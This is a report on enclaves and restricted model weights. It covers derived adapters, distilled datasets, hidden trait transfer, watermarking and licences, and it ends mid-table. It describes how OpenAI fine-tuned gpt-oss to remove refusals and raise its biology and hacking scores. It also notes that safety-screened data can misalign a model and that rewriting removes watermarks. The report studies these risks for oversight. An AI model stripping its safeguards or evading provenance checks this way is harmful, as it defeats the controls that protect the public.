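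These findings suggest that hidden traits in data made from restricted weights pose fairly little risk to the public, who don't have the base model. The people most exposed would be researchers at other approved institutions who train the same restricted model on the released file. If the holder built the restricted model from a public one, users of the public model could be exposed too. Most of the detailed experiments concern favourite animals in small models, so nobody knows how well they predict the transfer of more serious traits.

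Another problem, besides hidden traits, is that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026.

An enclave can look for hidden traits by asking which version of the model wrote the data. Data from the unmodified restricted model can carry only the traits that model already has. If the researcher had fine-tuned the model or given it a persona, the enclave could train one student on the researcher's file and another on similar data from the unmodified model, and compare their behaviour. With 10,000 examples and a small adapter, this would take fairly little compute. The checker still has to know what to ask the students about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that might help, which identifies an acquired trait from the student's adapter without seeing the training data.

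### What an enclave can check

Software can screen every item for hazardous content, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, and send suspicious items to a human reviewer. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items and misses 5% of hazardous ones. If a file has 10 million items, including 1,000 hazardous ones, the reviewer would have to read about 11,000 items, and 50 hazardous ones would leave unnoticed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the hazard, since one working recipe for a toxin matters more than 50 rude jokes.

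The volume of generated data is easy to measure. The enclave can count the items, measure their length, and note whether they include reasoning, scores or probabilities. It should also add up everything a project has released, as FSRDC does for statistics.

The software can find near-copies of training data by searching for long runs of words that also appear in the original text, or for protein sequences almost identical to a confidential one. The enclave can run this search for data that the researcher used inside it, but if the holder never shared the base model's training data with the enclave, the holder has to run the search for that data. Somebody also has to decide how close a match must be to count as a copy, which enclaves have not settled for trained models either.

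The enclave can also watermark the text so that its later use is detectable. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A model could reasonably continue with "overcast" or "grey", and normally the choice between them is random. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words. The watermark isn't visible in the text, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices follow it.

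In one common method, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, built on, the key and the preceding words give every candidate word v a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1. The model then picks the word with the highest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the word's probability. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4, the values are 0.81 and 0.16, and the model writes "overcast". Across all possible keys, each word still comes up as often as the model intended.

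To detect the watermark, the holder recalculates R for each word in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text scores 1 per word on average, and marked text scores about 1.5 where the model was choosing between two equally likely words. After 100 such choices, marked text should score about 150 and unmarked text about 100, and chance usually moves an unmarked score by only about 10. Where only one word is correct, as in much computer code and many factual statements, the watermark can't influence the choice of word, so it leaves no signal to detect. Short passages are also hard to test, and a complete rewrite removes the mark.

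A student trained on marked text picks up a trace of the same pattern. The holder can prompt the suspected student and use the key to test its word choices. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found such traces reliably detectable in varied settings, and focused on developers whose training data contains only a small proportion of marked text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, a mark passed to the student through scores alone and remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

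Membership inference is an alternative, but *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* points out that it requires the developer to have recorded all of the model's outputs. That requirement is a serious obstacle for a public chatbot, but an enclave can meet it fairly easily by keeping a copy of everything it releases.

Watermarks are harder to enforce when researchers have the weights, because researchers then control how the model picks its words and could turn the watermark off. The enclave would have to generate the final dataset itself, or the holder could train the watermark into the weights, as Gu and colleagues did in 2023. If each project had a different key, a trace of the watermark in a model trained on the data would also show which release the data came from. A watermark doesn't prevent anyone from training on the data, though.

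### Three requests

Suppose three researchers with access to the same restricted model each ask to take generated data out of the enclave. The reading times below assume one minute per item, which is optimistic for a long solution.

| Request | Time to read it all | Likely value as training material |
|---|---|---|
| 200 example answers for a paper | About 3 hours | Low |
| A benchmark of 5,000 test items | About 2 weeks for one person | Depends on whether it includes worked solutions |
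| 10 million worked solutions | About 100 years for one person | High |

A checker can read all 200 answers, as they would a table or graph, and should mainly check whether any single answer is hazardous or repeats private text. Some student models have been trained on as few as 1,000 examples. This set is well below that, though nobody has established a size below which release is safe. The project's running total matters more than the size of one set, since 50 papers of this size would contain 10,000 answers.

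For the benchmark, software can screen every item, and a person can read the flagged ones and a few hundred others. The 5,000 items are enough to help distill the restricted model if each includes its full reasoning. But other scientists usually need only the questions and correct answers to test their own models. The enclave could release those and keep the reasoning inside, which would remove most of the training value and hardly affect the research.

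The 10 million solutions requested fall between the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. Even if every solution is harmless, the enclave should treat this as a request to release a distilled model, because anyone who gets the file can use it to train one. Instead of releasing the whole file, the enclave could let other approved researchers use the data inside it, or release a small part of the data.

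Before deciding, the enclave could train a public model on the file and measure how much it improves. A large improvement would be a good reason to refuse, but a small one would be weaker evidence that the file is safe, because a stronger student might learn more from it, as the larger student did in *Solving Without Stopping*. The enclave should therefore run the test on the strongest public model it has the resources to train.

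## Whether restrictions follow a model or dataset to what is derived from it

Most enclaves and model developers use rules written in advance to decide whether something made from a restricted source stays restricted, so they do not judge every derived file from scratch.

A copy of a patient database is as confidential as the original, but a table that has passed an output check is not, so ONS lets researchers keep it indefinitely. A trained model falls somewhere in between, because it may retain a lot of its training data or almost none. So does a model distilled from restricted weights, which may have learned most of what the original can do or only how to solve one kind of maths problem.

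Institutions that hold confidential records handle models trained on those records in four main ways. Some never let the model leave the enclave. Some let researchers use it until their project ends and then require them to delete it. Some let researchers share it only with people who have accepted the same terms. Others let researchers release it if it passes an assessment. Developers who license model weights use versions of these rules too, and some extend them to the model's outputs.

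### No export

Genomics England lets researchers train models inside its enclave but not take them out. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to bring in a trained model after a review, or to train one on some of the data and apply it to the rest. They can also export accuracy figures and other results that meet the usual airlock rules. Genomics England won't approve a project that aims to train a model and then export it, so researchers will probably learn about the ban before they start work.

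UK LLC is equally strict. Its policy, last revised in December 2025, says no AI model of any type or intended use can leave its enclave "under any circumstances", in case participants' data is embedded in the weights. UK LLC acknowledges that researchers may want to train a model further on outside data or use it in a clinic. But it also forbids them to bring extra training data into the enclave with a model, so they can't easily combine outside data with UK LLC's there either.

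A ban has practical advantages. The enclave doesn't need staff who can attack a model, and nobody has to worry that someone will publish a better attack after a model is released.

But the outcome can depend on how a file is labelled. Suppose a researcher predicts hospital readmissions with a logistic regression that has six coefficients. A table of regression results listing those coefficients will normally pass the output check, and any reader can easily rebuild the model from it. But a ban on exporting models could block a saved model file containing the same six numbers. Neither policy gives a rule for telling a regression from an AI model.

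A ban does the most harm when a model would be useful to doctors, or when other scientists need to test it on different patients. Both organisations say their rules are under review.

### Delete at the end

NIH, the US health research agency, requires researchers to apply to use the controlled-access human genomic data it holds. Applicants sign an agreement not to share the data, or any "Data Derivatives", with anyone NIH has not approved.

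In March 2025 NIH put generative AI models and their weights in that category. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), an approved researcher can train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use. The researcher may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. To keep using it, the researcher can ask to renew the project.

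This rule doesn't depend on whether a model leaks anything, so a model trained with strong differential privacy gets the same treatment as one that reproduces parts of people's genomes. That makes the rule easy to apply but gives researchers no reason to build the safer model.

The notice covers only generative models and does not mention predictive ones, such as a model that estimates a person's risk of heart disease from their genetic variants. Predictive models can also reveal who was in their training data, though there is some logic to singling out generative models, because developers build them to produce data that resembles the training data.

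The notice is also awkwardly worded. One passage treats even training a generative model on controlled data as a violation, because it may risk disclosure, but a later passage allows approved users to continue training such models. The later passage is more specific, so researchers will probably follow it.

NIH relies on deletion partly because researchers have traditionally downloaded its genomic data to computers at their own institutions, where no airlock can hold a model back. NIH can ask a university to confirm that a researcher has deleted a model, but it can't easily find a copy left on a laptop. Deletion also makes research harder to check, because if someone questions a paper after the project has closed, the researcher can't go back to the model that produced the results.

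NIH presented the rule as temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published that May, described a pause on sharing and keeping the models. It asked for advice by 16 July on how serious the risk of leakage is, which privacy technologies reduce it, and what else might protect the data. NIH lists the comments it received in *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. It promised guidance on how researchers could share and keep these models, but set no date for it, and the rule lasts until the guidance appears.

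In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a wider reform that would set a single policy on which human data need controlled access and change its existing genomic policy. None of the changes to the genomic policy sets a rule for generative models. The closest is a proposal about imputation servers, which also rely on something derived from controlled data.

Imputation fills in gaps in a person's genetic data. An inexpensive genetic test reads only some of the points at which people differ, and software estimates the rest by comparing the person with a reference panel of people whose DNA has been read more completely. The panel is valuable to researchers, but it comes from controlled-access data. NIH's current solution is to keep the panel on a server. In NIH's example, a researcher uploads genetic data to the server and gets encrypted results back, and the server deletes the data after seven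 days.

Researchers can't currently build imputation panels or servers of their own from controlled-access data. NIH asked for views on allowing it under three conditions:

- The operator protects the underlying data from disclosure, including from attacks specific to imputation servers.
- The server meets NIH's security standards for controlled-access data.
- NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the server.

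This is essentially a query service. The same arrangement could work for some generative models, although NIH has not proposed it. In response to the draft, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments.

The comment period closed in March 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, the proposals were still under consideration.

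### The same terms travel

PhysioNet, a collection of medical data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets researchers share models trained on its restricted records, but only with people who have accepted the same conditions. Its best-known dataset, MIMIC, contains de-identified records from a Boston hospital. To use it, a researcher must complete training in research ethics, have PhysioNet confirm their identity, and sign an agreement not to share the data. In its guidance, PhysioNet tells researchers to treat datasets and models derived from these records as sensitive, and to share them through PhysioNet under the agreement that covers the source.

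In 2023, Eric Lehman and Alistair Johnson used PhysioNet to publish Clinical-T5, a group of language models trained on MIMIC's clinical notes. Anyone approved to read the notes can also apply for the models.

This approach largely avoids the need to measure leakage. If everyone who receives a model can already read the records it was trained on, they can't learn much about a patient from the model that they couldn't look up. NIH's exception for collaborators who are approved users rests on the same reasoning. Other scientists can also examine the model, which they can't do under an export ban.

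Requiring recipients of a model to be approved for its source data works less well when the model was trained on several restricted sources. A recipient would need approval for all of them, and very few people might have it. A model trained on hospital records from five countries might have no eligible recipients outside the team that made it.

Practice has also been looser than PhysioNet's guidance. In 2019 Emily Alsentzer and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT, a language model, on about two million MIMIC notes and put it on Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Lehman and others later tested whether they could recover which patients had which conditions from models of this kind. Simple methods mostly failed, so the early release may well have been harmless. But the researchers warned that better methods might succeed, and the release can't be undone.

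### Release after assessment

Some enclaves now release models that pass a test. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment, a health enclave, published a procedure for this in March 2026, built around the SACRO-ML software (Eastern England SDE, 2026). Researchers check their settings with the software, document the model's purpose and training, and submit the files. Output checkers use the software's results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision, or refuse it. DARE UK's *Early Adopters* lists a companion procedure for the staff who manage the airlock.

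This is a clear advance on 2022, when a survey of enclaves found none with a mature process for checking models. But a written procedure doesn't show how well the checks work, and attack-based tests have the same limits here.

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee takes a similar approach. According to HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, checking a model differs from checking a table because staff estimate how likely the model is to contain someone's record, rather than look for definite proof. They base the estimate on the type of model, the training settings and attacks that they run themselves. HIC reserves the right to refuse to release a model. To avoid wasted work, it asks researchers about their plans at the start and, according to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, may have them fill in a triage form.

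HIC also requires researchers who want to bring in a model trained on sensitive data elsewhere to show that the model is allowed in the enclave. They can provide an existing agreement, a demonstration that the model contains no individual records, or a formal statement to that effect. A formal statement is much weaker evidence than the attacks HIC runs on outgoing models. Accepting one is understandable, because HIC can't run most of those attacks without the other institution's training data. But it means that an enclave's staff may know little about the restrictions on the models already inside it.

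According to Brännvall and colleagues, the questionnaire that Findata uses in Finland covers how the researcher built the model and how people will use it, and attack testing is one question among many. Findata can therefore consider the recipient and the purpose as well as the model file.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law adopted in 2025, will make some kind of assessment compulsory in every member state. Each state will have a health data access body that permits researchers to use health records inside a secure processing environment. Article 73 allows only non-personal data to leave, and Brännvall and colleagues explain that the access body must review each download request to check this. Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029, so there is no record yet of how these bodies will treat trained models.

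Whether a model can leave the enclave will depend on whether it counts as personal data. The EDPB wants authorities to decide that case by case, with one exception. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), explains that the EDPB considers a model to contain personal data if it was specifically designed to produce or infer information about people in its training data. A model that looks up a named patient's likely diagnosis would therefore have to stay inside. A model that reads X-rays might be able to leave if extracting anyone's data from it is very unlikely.

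The European rule seems to let a model leave the secure processing environment only if it is non-personal, and data protection law then no longer restricts what people do with it. Nobody can download a model that is personal data, not even a hospital with excellent security that has accepted every condition the researcher accepted. The hospital would have to use it inside a secure processing environment. PhysioNet's approach of passing on a sensitive model under the same terms doesn't fit this rule.

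A model trained on unrestricted data isn't automatically unrestricted either. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on de-identified telephone records inside an enclave. The records may be anonymous to the company, because it can't import other data to compare them with. The model is then released to people outside the enclave, who do have access to other data. They argue that the model can be treated as anonymous without further assessment only if its recipients have no more information or resources than the people inside.

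### UK Biobank's test of what a model can do

UK Biobank also makes release depend on an assessment, but its questions about a model differ from those in most privacy tests. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* applies to any model trained on data about individual participants. The researcher owns the architecture and can license it freely. The researcher also owns the weights but must return them to UK Biobank so that other approved researchers can use them.

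The researcher may give the trained model to other people unless someone could use it in one of three ways:

- to retrieve real data about participants, in whole or part
- to generate equivalent data about individuals, whether real or synthetic
- to create a research environment "equivalent or comparable to using participant-level data"

If any of these is possible, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as giving people direct access to the data, which it forbids.

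The first condition concerns confidentiality, which the attacks in earlier sections test. The other two cover much more. Suppose a researcher uses strong differential privacy to train a model that generates 500,000 fictional participants with realistic combinations of genes, diets and diseases. The model would pass a privacy test, because nobody could learn much from it about any real volunteer. It would still fail UK Biobank's test, because other researchers could study the fictional participants instead of applying for access to the real data.

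UK Biobank therefore protects its access process as well as its participants. It doesn't want its data "(or its equivalent)" to reach researchers who have not gone through that process. Its reasons go beyond privacy, because the process lets it control who does research on its volunteers and for what purpose. But a volunteer might reasonably wonder why UK Biobank would block a safe synthetic dataset that could help more scientists study disease.

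UK Biobank's policy doesn't define "comparable", so many models will be hard to classify. A model that estimates diabetes risk from age, weight and a blood test produces one number per person, so it can't replace a database with thousands of variables. Yet anyone can run it on a million invented people and get a million synthetic results. A model that predicts 200 diseases from 500 measurements comes closer to replacing the database, and a model that can predict any variable from any others comes closer still.

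The researcher decides whether a model meets the test, and is not required to attack the model, measure anything or get a second opinion. Until the 2026 incident, this decision was the only barrier. The arrangement is poor because the researcher wants to publish, and because judging a model is much harder than checking that a table has no small counts.

### What licences for model weights cover

A developer who shares model weights can also decide what happens to anything made from them, usually through a licence that permits use of the weights on certain conditions. Five examples show how much these conditions vary.

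Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Google DeepMind has had a similar arrangement since November 2024 for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. It decides at its own discretion which academic and non-profit researchers receive the weights.

The other three licences let anyone download the weights. The BigScience research project wrote the Responsible AI License (RAIL) in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. The licence forbids a list of harmful uses, and developers of other models, including Stable Diffusion, adopted versions of it. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025.

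| Licence | Fine-tuned version | Model trained on the outputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Non-commercial research only | Non-commercial research only | Non-commercial research only |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Presumably can't leave the organisation | Banned if it predicts structures as AlphaFold 3 does | Public, but non-commercial and with the terms attached |
| RAIL (2022) | Must carry the list of forbidden uses | Must carry the list if it imitates the original | No ownership claimed |
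| Llama 4 (2025) | Must carry Meta's licence | Name must begin with "Llama" | Few conditions |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Must carry a copyright notice | Explicitly allowed | No conditions |

The AlphaFold 3 terms forbid sharing the weights outside the researcher's organisation. A fully fine-tuned version contains most of the original weights almost unchanged, so sharing it would very probably break this rule. It is less clear whether sharing an unmerged adapter would, since the adapter can't be used without the original weights. LLaMA's licence raised a similar problem, which Vicuna's developers avoided by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's.

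Whether AlphaFold 3's terms allow someone to train a model on its outputs depends partly on how similar that model is to AlphaFold 3. A laboratory can publish thousands of predicted structures with a paper, as long as it tells readers that the terms still apply. Another university could then use those structures in non-commercial work to train a model that predicts how well an enzyme survives heat, but not to train a rival structure predictor. OpenAI similarly forbids customers who never see its weights from using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

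This restriction protects the developer's position more than it prevents any particular harm. It would forbid training a structure predictor on AlphaFold 3's outputs to help a university study malaria, because that model would be "similar" to AlphaFold 3. It might not cover a model trained on the same outputs to design toxins, though the terms have separate rules on harmful use.

RAIL has the broadest definition of a derivative. It includes modified versions and any model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal activity or outputs so that the new model performs similarly. Its examples are distillation and training on synthetic data. A distilled model is therefore a derivative under RAIL, even though it contains none of the original's weights and provenance tests would classify it as independent.

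The phrase about performing similarly is ambiguous. A student model that learns only to solve algebra problems from a general chatbot performs similarly to it on algebra but differently on everything else. Under RAIL, the developer of a derivative can sell or publish it but must make the next user accept the same list of forbidden uses.

RAIL also has a practical gap. BigScience claimed no rights in the text its model generates, so a user can post a million of the model's answers online without any conditions. Someone else might then train a model on them without having seen the licence. RAIL would class the new model as a derivative, but its developer never agreed to RAIL. The AlphaFold 3 terms handle this better because the notice must accompany the outputs, so the next user at least knows about the condition.

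Meta has become less strict about outputs. Its 2023 licence for Llama 2 banned people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced that ban with the naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta still requires a separate licence from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, which affects only a few of its largest competitors.

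None of these licences stops people from repeating the work. Within days of the release of AlphaFold 3's weights, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy trained on public data, and allowed others to use it commercially. The team had not derived Boltz-1 from Google DeepMind's weights or outputs, so AlphaFold 3's terms did not apply.

### Promises and enforcement

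An airlock can stop a file before it leaves, while a licence and NIH's deletion requirement rely on people's promises to follow the rules. Some enclaves use both kinds of control. UK LLC, for example, regularly audits researchers' projects and outputs to make sure that models are used only within the project it approved.

A promise not to share model weights can fail quickly, as happened with LLaMA. About a week after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or links, but copies kept circulating.

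A licence is a contract, so it binds the people who accept it. The person who leaked LLaMA had presumably broken one, or got the weights from someone who had. The thousands of people who downloaded the leaked copy hadn't accepted a licence. Meta could still rely on copyright against them, but it isn't settled in the United States whether copyright protects weights, which a computer calculates automatically from data. If it doesn't, a holder may have little legal control over models derived from its weights after a leak.

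A licence condition can be hard to rely on even when it is easy to check. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it had made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. Meta's licence required the name of such a model to begin with "Llama", so DeepSeek broke the licence unless the two companies had a private agreement. This mattered little, since the name still shows where the model came from, but a condition on how people use a model inside their own company would be far harder to check.

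Funders have had trouble monitoring even the original data. NIH cites a report in which the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended that NIH proactively and comprehensively monitor whether researchers protect its genomic data properly. NIH doesn't yet do this for the original data, so it is unlikely to notice if someone keeps a model after their project closes.

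UK Biobank did at least ban four Chinese hospitals in the 2026 incident, although for the loss of participants' records and not for sharing a model. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*, many research groups still hold participants' data they downloaded before 2024, and UK Biobank has accepted a recommendation to have exported data removed. Deleting those files won't remove any models the groups have trained on them. Inoue argues that technical measures such as audit logs have to be tied to institutions accountable for what happens to the data later. For models, that would mean recording which ones each group had trained and making its university responsible for them.

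The strongest enforcement has come from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has required companies to delete models built from improperly collected data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with them. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

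These cases show that a legal restriction can follow data into a model. Enforcement was relatively easy because the agency could order each company to delete models the company controlled, but a deletion order would do little about published weights.

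## Could output checking govern what researchers derive from restricted weights?

Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a holder of restricted weights has good reason to check derived files before they leave. Secure data enclaves have checked statistics in this way for decades. The argument for copying them is that output checking works for statistics because six things are true, and that it should work for derived artifacts if the same things are true of them:

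1. People can state the harm as a property of the output.
2. Most requests belong to types known to be low-risk.
3. A checker can test for the harmful property at a tolerable cost.
4. An enclave can track the risk from many releases together.
5. A researcher can usually alter an unsafe output and still use it.
6. The checker is competent and independent.

No developer appears to have run an output check on files that outside researchers derived from its restricted weights. The evidence comes from related work, such as tests of models before public release, pilots in which outsiders studied private systems, and proposals for sharing biology models.

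### Stating the harm as a property of a file

A checker reviewing a table wants to know whether a reader could learn something new about a particular person. That depends partly on what readers already know, but the checker can usually work it out from the table and some context.

A holder of restricted weights can define some harms just as precisely. One is the release of a working copy of the base model, which a merged model contains and an unmerged adapter normally doesn't. Another is the release of a generated dataset that repeats a private document, though someone must first decide how close a match counts as repetition.

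Dangerous capability is harder to define. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Carter and Butchello (2026) explain that the risk depends on what a model can do and on how likely someone is to succeed in causing harm with it. Judging that likelihood takes knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, where they get stuck and what other tools they have, none of which a checker can find in the file.

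For developers without this expertise, they offer a rougher scale with four levels:

| Risk level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity |
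| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data on how variants function |

A model may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. An enclave could check most of this from the project's records without running the model.

A fine-tuned model can do things that the restricted model couldn't, whereas a statistical table can't contain more information about people than the data behind it. A researcher who starts with a level 2 model and adds new laboratory data on a dangerous virus might produce a level 4 model. The enclave therefore has to assess each derived artifact directly rather than assume it is no more dangerous than the model it came from.

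### How many requests would be routine

Output checking is practical for statistics because checkers can clear most requests quickly. Research on AI models also produces many simple results. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published AI safety papers and interviews with researchers about the access they needed. Researchers who measure what models can do mostly need to send many prompts and record the answers. They usually publish scores, graphs and a few example answers.

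Researchers who study how models work internally need much deeper access, including access to activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing an input. Alignment researchers often have to fine-tune models, but they don't always need to publish the new weights.

Ritchie's team sorted statistics into groups by risk. Nobody has published an equivalent for research on restricted weights, but it might look like this:

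| Output | Likely risk | What a checker would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and error rates | Low | Confidential details of the model |
| Graphs | Low | Raw data embedded in the file |
| Short excerpts of answers | Low, after reading | Hazardous instructions, private text |
| Code | Depends on the project | Hidden data, a dangerous training recipe |
| Activations or next-token probabilities in bulk | High | Whether someone could use them to copy the model |
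| Unmerged adapters | Depends on the training | Removed safeguards, private data, use with other models |
| Large generated datasets | High | Value as training material |
| Complete sets of weights | High | Everything the model could be trained to do |

An output checker could easily mistake a file of activations for ordinary numerical results. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can work out the weights approximately. They add that even a model's size can be sensitive, because it gives competitors a target. They would share such details only with trusted researchers who agree not to pass them on, which could prevent those researchers from publishing some results.

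Most requests would probably be routine for a group that tests chatbots, but perhaps not for a group that builds biology models. Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals and many funders expect researchers to make their data and tools openly available. A biologist's most important output may therefore be the model itself, which would need the slowest kind of check.

### Fine-tuning a model towards harm before releasing it

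A checker can review a page of scores in minutes. To review a set of weights, the checker has to find out what a hostile recipient could train the model to do, which may be far more than the model can do before that training.

OpenAI tried to measure this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, a process called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one this good from scratch.

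The test had four parts:

1. OpenAI removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model's general abilities survived.
2. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. It also used another model to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
3. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
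4. OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, one of its own closed models, and three public ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

One biology test shows why the refusals had to be removed first. The test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts scored about 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts. A checker who tested only the submitted version would have learned that it refused, but not how well it could answer once the refusals were removed.

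The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking results hardly improved. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

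OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so they acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't fine-tune the three public models towards harm, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

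Governments and outside groups also test models for dangerous capabilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model does when it stops refusing, but not what an attacker could add through further training.

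The full procedure is too expensive for routine use. A million-dollar test is reasonable before a company releases a leading model to the world, but if an enclave received 200 requests a year to release adapters and small models, testing them all this way would cost $200 million. An enclave could instead start with the cheapest checks, as Preen and Smith suggest for privacy attacks. Staff would first look at the subject and the training data, then remove the refusals and run standard tests, and reserve malicious fine-tuning for the few files that came close to a limit. This would miss some capabilities that emerge only with expensive training, but a group making a model that predicts crop yields should not have to pay for a bioweapons test.

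### Why marginal capability changes over time

A high score on a dangerous task doesn't settle whether to release a file, because people may be able to do the task just as well with a public model. The checker needs to know the file's marginal capability: what a recipient could do with it that they could not do with what is already public. On a single test, this is roughly

M = C(file) − C(best public alternative)

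where C is the score after the same malicious fine-tuning. Suppose a distilled model scores 60 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and the best public model scores 50. M is 10, and the enclave refuses to release the file. A year later somebody publishes a model that scores 65. The distilled model still scores 60, but releasing it would no longer give anyone a better tool for this task.

A table's smallest count, by contrast, never changes, and an old table may become more dangerous as other people publish data that someone could combine with it. With model files, time usually helps the checker, so an enclave can keep a refused file and test it again every six months. That is better for the researcher than a permanent refusal, although a year is a long wait for someone who needs to publish.

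The comparison has to use current public models. Those in OpenAI's test all date from 2025, and a checker who still used them would overestimate how much a new file adds. Each time a much better public model appears, staff would have to fine-tune it and run the tests again.

Small differences are also hard to measure. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 52 questions. If two equally good models each try every question once and get about half right, chance alone can put them 19 points apart. Reducing that to five points would take about 770 questions, or fewer if the models tend to miss the same questions. A rule that allows a marginal capability of up to three points could not be reliably enforced with a 52-question test.

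A rule based only on marginal capability can also let risk build up. If the rule allows each release to score three points above the best public model, ten releases could raise the best public score by 30 points, because each one becomes the new baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. An enclave would therefore need a fixed ceiling for the most dangerous tasks, even if a public model was already close to it.

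### Keeping count across releases

An enclave can track some of the risks from combining outputs more easily for weights than for statistics. It holds the base model, so it can test whether a set of merged models would together reveal the weights, and it can count how many generated answers each project has taken out.

Even a register shared by every institution with access would not record answers that people get elsewhere. If the holder also sells access to the restricted model as a chatbot, limiting a university to 10,000 ordinary answers achieves little, because a customer can buy far more. The enclave should concentrate its checks on outputs that customers can't get, such as full probabilities or answers from a version without safeguards.

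Combinations of capabilities are harder to track. One project might release a model that designs proteins, and another a dataset about making proteins stable in air. Each could be fairly harmless alone. Nobody knows how to predict the combined result from the separate scores. As with differencing, there would also be too many combinations to test, so an enclave could realistically test only those that an expert found worrying.

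### Changing a file so that it can leave

Generated datasets allow compromises similar to merging categories in a table, such as removing the worked reasoning or releasing a small sample. If a paper only needs to show that fine-tuning improved a model, a graph may be enough.

Output-checking methods don't work well for weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests resembles suppressing a cell in a table, except that the information remains in the weights. OpenAI removed such refusals with one extra stage of training.

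Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, though OpenAI's results were not very encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in this way.

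A developer can also release a weaker model. EvolutionaryScale lets people use its full biology model, ESM3, on the company's servers and publishes a smaller version for academic research. A research group could do the same with a distilled model, if the small version were still good enough for other scientists to check the work.

### Four ways to share a derived artifact

If a file isn't safe to publish and nobody can make it safe, the enclave can still change who uses it and where. There are four workable designs:

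| Design | Best suited to | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
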